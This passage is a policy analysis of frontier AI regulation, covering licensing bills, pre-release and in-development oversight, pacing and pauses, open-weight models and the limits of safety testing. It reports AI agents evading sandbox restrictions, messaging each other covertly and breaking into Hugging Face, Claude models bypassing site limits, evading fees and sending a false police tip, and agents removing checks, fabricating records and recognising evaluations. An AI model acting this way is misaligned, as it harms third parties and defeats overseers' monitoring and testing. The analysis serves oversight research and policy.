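FRONTIER requires the Under Secretary to consider gains in efficiency when reviewing the threshold but lets them only raise it, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction and also designate individual models that fall below it.

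The AI Kill Switch Act would miss a new model in its first months on sale, because it covers a system offered to others only if that system earned its operator at least $500 million the year before. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Act also leaves out incidents that happen during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

A better law would use computing power only to decide which developers must run a first set of ability tests, then use the results to decide what else those developers must do. The tests would need updating too, but a regulator can replace a test faster than Congress can amend a statute.

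### The regulator may be weak

A regulator that can't understand the evidence will approve whatever it gets or delay everything. CAISI would also need much more money to put evaluators inside several companies at once, as SAFE requires.

Political independence is a separate problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it would let one politician choose a very powerful regulator.

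Congress could fix these faults by requiring Senate confirmation, making the regulator publish its reasons for each decision, and funding it through fees, as drug companies' fees help pay for FDA reviews. FRONTIER charges developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register. Even a weak regulator with legal powers could demand to see a model, which today's CAISI cannot do.

### Large firms can afford the rules

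Fixed costs are harder on small companies, so FRONTIER adds duties as companies grow. A developer needs a framework and a yearly audit once it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Even a $10 million audit would be at most 1% of that spending. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model would not come close to these figures.

Licensing is more likely than auditing to favor large firms, because they have more lawyers and better contacts, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits for a decision. Jayapal's plan is the clearest example, since a growing company would eventually need an act of Congress to stay in business. Setting a deadline for decisions and publicly explaining each refusal would help smaller firms more than an exemption would. Any exemption based on size would need a limit, because a small company's model can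 be just as dangerous as a large one's.

### Where the duties would fall

Supporters disagree about who should run the tests. The EU's law puts this duty on developers, FRONTIER and MONITOR would use independent organisations, and SAFE would use government evaluators. Most supporters want a public authority to set the standard. The exception is FRONTIER, which would leave much of it to the developer's own framework.

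A licensing law would move the release decision to the regulator. Under the other laws and bills, the developer would still decide, but an official could overrule it.

Developers would pay for their own tests and for outside auditors, but FRONTIER would forbid them from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result. Taxpayers would pay for government evaluators unless Congress charged developers a fee.

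The developer should still be liable for harm its model causes after a regulator approves it. Drug law supports this. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the maker from a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. If approval ended liability, Larkfield would have a reason to do the minimum needed to get Heron approved and ignore any danger the regulator hadn't asked about.

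SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That would help a hospital if Heron broke into its network without being told to. It might not help if a criminal had told Heron to, because Heron would then have done what its user intended.

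## The view that oversight must begin before a model is ready for release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator that examined every model due for release would not have seen it. Supporters of earlier oversight therefore want someone outside the company to check models, or limit how fast they improve, while developers are still building them.

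### METR's argument

METR made the case in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The argument has three steps:

1. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger the people who use them, such as cars, toys and medical devices.
2. A powerful model can harm people who have never used it, and can do so before it goes on sale. Thieves could steal it, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue a goal nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.
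3. All of this can happen before a test at release, so that test comes too late to prevent it.

Theft is the hardest of these dangers to undo. Larkfield, the invented developer, can cut off access for an employee who misuses Heron, and it can switch Heron off if the model misbehaves. But thieves can steal a model that nobody is running, so the risk lasts as long as Larkfield keeps the trained parameters. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, which needs strong security long before anyone makes a product from it.

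METR proposes that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and forecast a model's abilities so that they don't build one their protections can't handle. It also wants them to secure their existing models before training stronger ones, and to monitor how staff and AI agents use them. It calls for developers to publish their rules for deciding when to train a more powerful model, and for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely was a small step in this direction.

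METR still wants tests before release, since customers can misuse a model too. Its paper shows which dangers those tests miss, but not how likely those dangers are. The paper described no real incidents, though one occurred eighteen months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work on very difficult problems separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into outside systems to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

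| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | Security staff investigate an outage the agents caused, then repair the system |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an attack |
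| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had noticed the intruders on its own and begun containing them before the two companies made contact. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating, so the tests resumed.

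OpenAI could have caught the agents sooner with software it already had, which reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but it had not run that software on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring.

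OpenAI restricted access to the model and paused some training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in certain kinds of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The incident also complicates the case for early testing, because a test caused it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see how well they could hack. Running more such tests on less familiar models could cause more break-ins, so earlier testing is safe only with better containment and monitoring.

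Testers may also need to watch agents in groups, because a test of a single agent would miss how agents influence each other. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part.

### What Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. A week later, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests, the earliest in April. Nobody at the company had noticed for about three months. In one case, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

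In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside parties, and briefly paused its own. But better defences would solve only part of the problem. A later investigation by Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

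On October 9 Anthropic reported more incidents, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the incidents happened during evaluations, but in one, Claude Mythos 5 was working for a researcher at the company and got data from a state agency without paying the fee.

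The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model already on sale. While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Haiku sent it on July 18, and Anthropic did not find it until September 28. The police heard about it only in October and called the delay "unacceptable".

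Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Trump administration said it would now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

These cases are good evidence for one of METR's three dangers, harmful behaviour by the model itself. They don't show that thieves have stolen an unreleased model or that employees have misused one. The delays are more worrying than most of the actions, because a company can't stop behaviour it hasn't noticed.

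### From earlier tests to a ban

People who think oversight must begin before release disagree about how early to act and whether to slow development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano want a pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefer limits that let development continue.

| Remedy | What it restricts | Some supporters | How to check |
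|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | Staff use of an untested model | METR, Amodei | Dated test results and access records |
| Continuous oversight | Nothing directly, but outsiders watch development | Charnock and colleagues, Amodei | Evaluators inside the company |
| Pacing | How fast models improve | Amodei, Pachocki | Ability tests, computing records, waiting periods |
| Pause | All frontier development for a time | AI Futures Project, Christiano | Inspections in every participating country |
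| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI far more capable than people | Signatories of the October 2025 statement | No agreed method |

Testing before internal use still lets a developer work as fast as it likes if the tests go well. Amodei wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let regulators block either step if the risk were unacceptable.

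Continuous oversight would help with problems that appear between tests. An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May might have asked why agents were exchanging messages. But oversight is only useful if the evaluator can reach somebody with authority to stop the work.

Proposals for pacing AI development differ in what they would limit. Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't specify the thresholds. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could better understand and monitor their models.

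But a developer could cheat on such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly, because it would never expect a word like "zero". They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve during development. Suppose CAISI told Larkfield that its models could improve at most 1.5 times as fast as they did last year. Enforcing that limit would require measuring the rate of improvement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether a company had obeyed such a limit. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can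 measure the frontier at all.

A pause makes some of these measurements unnecessary because it stops the work. Christiano wants one until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Semafor's *View* describes the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. The aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

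In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei never explains that last belief. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country and company, which would show whether Amodei mainly objects to losing a race or to stopping at all.

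**A ban on superintelligence** would not affect today's models, but it may never end, because scientists and the public might never give the approval that the 2025 statement requires. Inspectors would have to stop developers before anyone built a superintelligent system, so they would need to rely on an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power used. The ban would then also restrict some less dangerous models.

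### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

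Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later ones more capable, but safety and security research is exempt. This gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

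Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate uses a computer model from the AI Futures Project, where he works, of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. It compares when dangerous capabilities arrive in the model with and without the delay. The model produces a wide range of outcomes because its inputs are uncertain.

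The number is small because the estimate assumes research continues during the delay. Suppose Larkfield postpones training Heron's successor by 42 days, and that the new model would have made its research 6% faster. Larkfield keeps finding better methods in the meantime and can use them when training starts. It mainly loses the new model's help, worth about two and a half days of research (6% of 42). If Larkfield stopped all its research, it would lose the full 42 days.

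Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. It also estimates only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be. Six weeks spent securing an AI model against theft could be worthwhile even if the next one arrives almost on schedule.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same computer model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. But the two-month estimate assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

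In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same computer model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence. They found the delay modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The estimated gain of about four months is shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had written about in September.

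### Rivals who do not slow down

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company that does it alone. A law could make all the companies wait. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require this with almost no further preparation.

An American law would not bind China, but Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American developers to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

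That is a good answer for a slowdown of a few months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The objection about rivals is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against the waits Amodei proposes.

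### Who could check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to start training. The post's one reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic had already mentioned it to investors in October, in a securities filing where a false statement carries legal risk.

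The 14-day wait is easier to check if evaluators work inside the company. Suppose Larkfield finishes training Heron on March 1. An evaluator could look at the records for the next two weeks to see who used Heron and for what. But if an engineer asks Heron to make the monitoring software run faster, and the same change makes training faster, the evaluator has to decide whether that was safety research. Larkfield could also say that Heron's training finished earlier than it did. A law would need to define "safety research" and when training is finished, and let someone other than Larkfield settle the doubtful cases.

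Checking AI companies in another country is much harder, since evaluators can't simply go to a Chinese company and ask for its records. Testing before internal use and continuous oversight can start at home without an agreement on inspections, but a long international pause wouldn't be safe without one.

### The research that would be lost

Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI down could delay new medicines and useful robots. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, but they favour preparing now for a possible slowdown through policies that would do little harm if the fears proved wrong.

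Supporters of a pause reply that people haven't yet made full use of existing models. According to Semafor, current capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped. That reduces the harm a pause would do but doesn't eliminate it, because some cures may need models that nobody has built yet.

Restrictions can also hinder safety research. Anthropic's tests without live internet access are safer, but they reveal less about how Claude behaves on real websites. If a pause stopped companies from training new models, researchers could not study problems that appear only in stronger ones. Exempting safety research from the pause would help, but it would also give companies an excuse to keep training. The fairest way to judge an exemption is by whether outsiders can check how companies use it.

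### How the duties change

Developers would run tests during training and before internal use, and independent or government evaluators would check their work throughout. A public agency would set the safety standard for each stage. Under a pause or ban, governments would also have to agree on what research to forbid.

Someone would have to decide whether a company may train a model, then whether its staff may use it, and finally whether the company may release it. Amodei would leave these decisions with the developer unless a regulator intervened, while a pause would temporarily take them away from the developer.

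Developers would pay for the tests, the security and the idle time, and taxpayers would pay for any government evaluators. Delays would also hurt patients and customers.

The developer would be responsible even for harm caused by a model it never released. Product liability law fits such cases poorly because it covers things companies sell, and Hugging Face had not bought the model that attacked it. Ordinary negligence law is a better fit because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Amodei wants companies to keep that duty of care even if they follow every safety rule.

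## The view that releases should not need prior approval

People who oppose prior approval would leave the release decision with developers, as the White House accord does. They make three independent arguments: society adapts to new dangers better than it predicts them, publishing models openly is safer than having a few closed ones, and delaying releases helps China and holds back defenders.

### Resilience instead of restriction

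The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI transformative, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so defences must work even against attackers who have one.

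In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they distrust controls on release. Limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think rival states can match frontier models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control what researchers publish.

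Opponents of prior approval would rather strengthen the likely targets. When worms spread across the early internet, software companies improved their patching and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. For years, free automated tools have been available that find flaws far faster than people can. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

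The essay recommends using AI to help test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, it recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who didn't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan support some regulation, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They think voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which Kapoor wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, also supports preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring, which would require some oversight before release. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting releases as a precaution when a less restrictive defence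 would work, though they accept that precaution is sometimes justified.

The weak point of this view is that governments have to build much of this resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that building it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government isn't known for doing these things well. If Congress can't set up a competent licensing office, it may also fail to protect thousands of hospitals.

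Recent attacks suggest that the defences are not ready. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency has confirmed AI-assisted intrusions at organisations including critical infrastructure operators, and that its British counterpart has seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. Many of the flaws were familiar, and better patching would probably have stopped some of these attacks. This supports the argument for resilience, but the patching had not happened in time.

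A second problem is that nobody can prepare for a danger they haven't thought of. The journalist Derek Thompson makes this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the essay that Kapoor and Narayanan were answering. He argues that AI develops abilities its makers did not expect. Narayanan (2026) accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework might stop applying after a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, the situation that most worries people who want oversight during development.

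Some harms also can't be undone. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but better defences after an engineered pandemic would not bring back the people who died. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, therefore covers prevention as well as detection, attribution and recovery. It discusses the risks of general-purpose AI models under prevention. Testing a model before release also helps resilience, because defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for.

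### Making developers pay afterwards

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favours "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* describes this as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Under such a system, the main legal pressure on a developer is the risk that people it harms will sue.

This approach has advantages over licensing. A court can look at what Heron did, so no regulator has to predict its behavior before release. Larkfield knows Heron best, so it decides how much testing is worthwhile, and it pays if it gets this wrong. A careful company doesn't have to wait for an official to read its application.

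But if Larkfield were worth only $10 billion, a $50 billion disaster would leave $40 billion unpaid. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making up for this by charging extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose Heron does $10 million of damage at a clinic, and one in every 1,000 such accidents would turn into the $50 billion disaster. The court would add a thousandth of the unpaid $40 billion, or $40 million, and Larkfield would owe $50 million in total.

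Larkfield would then have a reason to prevent the disaster while it still had money to lose. However, the court would need a believable estimate of the one-in-1,000 chance, and frontier AI experts' estimates of such risks differ by much more than a factor of ten. The disaster might also happen before any smaller accident.

Compulsory insurance is better established. Each American nuclear plant carries about $500 million of cover, and plant owners share the cost of a bigger accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress would decide who pays. But nuclear plants also need a licence to operate, so they are a precedent for requiring insurance alongside prior approval, and a poor one for requiring it instead.

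Victims must also prove that the developer is to blame. If a criminal used Heron, Larkfield will blame the criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning could help Larkfield, because they object to restricting companies that are "not directly responsible" for the harm. A court may wonder why a developer should pay for misuse if it isn't responsible enough to face restrictions. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace approval needs to answer this, and the clearest answer is a law stating when a developer must pay for what its users do.

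### The open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and groups published a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Hugging Face and Modal, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that month, also signed.

The signatories argue that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects many people. Anyone can study an open-weight model, look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Customers who use open-weight models can keep their data on their own computers and don't have to depend on one supplier. The signatories also want defenders to have models comparable to those attackers use.

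The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for the last point, since The Decoder reports that the company used open-weight models to fend off the attack. *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset*, in The Indian Express, adds that with open-weight models "no single government can switch them off", which matters to countries such as India after Washington made Anthropic suspend two models for foreigners in June.

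The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is only partly right. Programmers can read source code, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, so outsiders mostly learn about an open model by testing it. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a flaw. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found had been in public code for 27 years. And while a fix to open-source software protects the users who install it, a criminal can keep using the old copy of a dangerous model even after its developer releases a safer one.

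Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three big developers missing from the first list of signatories, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed, which weakens the suspicion that they were acting out of financial interest.

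Several of the letter's signatories also support restraint. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the September accord, as did Musk's xAI, and Microsoft joined the Paris Call. OpenAI went further and asked for mandatory rules and for standards on when to stop development. Supporting restraint is compatible with signing the letter, which opposes banning open weights and "premature restrictions" but praises testing.

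Lehane tries to reconcile them by arguing that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, and the ability-based rules that OpenAI wants would then cover some of them. Anthropic did not sign, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company has said it never advocated a ban.

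### Why open-weight models are hard to license

A regulator can approve a closed model with conditions. It might require Larkfield to keep a filter against biological weapons, watch for misuse and withdraw Heron if something goes wrong. None of this works once Larkfield has published Heron's parameters. The regulator would have to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could plausibly make, and could not reverse its decision after publication.

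The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a new release. If 2,000 people publish modified versions of Heron, reviewing each one would be impractical, but ignoring them would let somebody publish a version trained to write malware. A foreign developer could also publish a similar model from a country that requires no approval.

But these difficulties are also reasons to test open-weight models before release. Modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", according to the letter itself. Suppose Heron helps criminals do $5 million of damage a month, and Larkfield discovers this after two months. If Heron is closed, Larkfield can fix it and limit the damage to $10 million. If Heron is open, the damage continues until the victims improve their defences. If that takes three years, the total is $180 million. A test that found the problem before release would prevent 18 times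 as much damage if Heron were open.

Lawsuits are also less useful here, because a victim may be unable to show which model an attacker used, and the person who modified it may be anonymous or have no money.

A waiting period would suit open-weight models better than a full licence. The developer would first offer the model over the internet, where it can still be withdrawn, and publish the parameters later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something like this with Kimi K3, which it launched on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the parameters by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval and published their first results on July 23. They had time for only a limited set of hacking tests and no power to delay the release, but the case shows that a developer can allow time for outside testing without giving up an open release.

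### Competition with China

The Treasury objects to a pause on the grounds that China would not join in, which is also an argument against slow approvals. Trump's officials have been more relaxed about the size of the American lead. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick celebrated them as proof that the United States was still ahead.

Estimates of the American lead over China depend on what people measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4, tested in April, was about eight months behind the best American models overall. Kimi K3 then beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of one kind of coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the lead. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi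 K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says he thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practice and guesses that it was about six months behind.

The best evidence on hacking comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

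| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network takeover | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Attacks that could run any code on the target, in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

A lead of four to eight months is big enough for a short review. A thirty-day review would take up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the developer would lose less than that because it can continue its research while officials test a finished model. The argument is much stronger against a licence that takes a year.

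Releasing an American model can also help Chinese developers, who can train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. By late July the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar. Holding back an American model therefore also delays its Chinese rivals a little.

The claim about defenders is more convincing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the time before powerful attack tools become widespread a "defenders window". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggests that this window now lasts four to seven months, since recent open-weight models matched closed ones released that much earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If an open-weight model as good as Heron will appear in five months, hospitals that get Heron today have five months to fix their software. A three-month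 review would leave them two. Giving vetted partners access during the review would preserve their full five months, but small hospitals and schools could easily be left off the list.

But speed doesn't protect anyone for long, because dangerous abilities spread anyway. Kimi K3 trailed badly on average, but it took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A well-guarded company would probably notice the failed attempts, but a small one might not.

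Supporters of licensing face this problem too. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls have worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones. An American licence could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, but it can't prevent it. The delay is useful mainly if people spend it patching software and screening DNA orders.

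### Who would carry the duties

Developers would test their own models and decide whether to release them. Outsiders could test open-weight models once they were available, and governments could offer voluntary tests. Developers and industry groups would write most of the standards, and courts would decide after an accident whether a company had been careful enough.

Developers would pay for their own tests, but somebody else would have to pay for most of the work on resilience. Large companies can afford to protect themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* promises significant resources for organisations that can't, but a national programme for schools, hospitals and power grids would need public money.

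The developer would be liable for harm in court, but could pay only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Victims and taxpayers would bear the rest of the losses, and nearly all of them if nobody could trace a modified open-weight model. Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap, but an insurer might insist on independent tests and refuse to cover a model that failed them. If the law required insurance before release, that refusal would block the model, so the developer would still need prior approval, but from a private company.

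## Can testing find the dangers in the time available?

An insurer deciding whether to cover Heron, the invented model, would rely on test results. So would a regulator, a government tester and the safety staff at Larkfield, Heron's developer. They would all be assuming that tests find most of the important dangers before the model reaches users.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose Larkfield gives Heron n tasks in which it could copy a password, and it never does. If Heron's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Larkfield can reject any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest rate it can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

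After 3,000 clean trials, Larkfield can be 95% confident only that Heron fails less than 0.1% of the time. At ten million uses a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, Larkfield would need 30 million clean trials. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, since one attack on a hospital could do far more harm than 10,000 rude replies.

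A small test can still show a large improvement. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Fifty trials without a failure would be enough to show that the newer model does much better on this test, because they would rule out any rate above about 6%. They would not rule out a rate of 1 in 20, which is far too high for a model that does millions of tasks.

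The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. If Larkfield's 3,000 tasks are small variations on 30 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. If its monitoring catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Making tests resemble real use is the hardest of these conditions to meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter, and that some failures are too rare to appear in routine use. The company therefore has AI agents search for failures as well, adapting each attempt to the result of the last. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can find a failure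 that 3,000 ordinary trials would miss. But because the search is designed to produce failures, it is poor evidence of how often they happen in ordinary work.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation fails if a model behaves differently in tests. Suppose Heron copies passwords in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96% of tests. It would then behave as it does in real tasks in only 120 of Larkfield's 3,000 trials, and there is about a 30% chance that it would copy no passwords in those 120 (0.99¹²⁰). In that case, Larkfield would report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. If Heron recognised every test, running more trials wouldn't reveal the copying.

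The 96% figure comes from a real result, but that result measures something weaker. On December 2, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

This shows that testers can't expect the model to assume a scenario is real, but not that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test or behaved differently as a result. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model asks itself the same question during ordinary work. If it did so in 96% of real tasks, it might be unable to tell them apart from tests.

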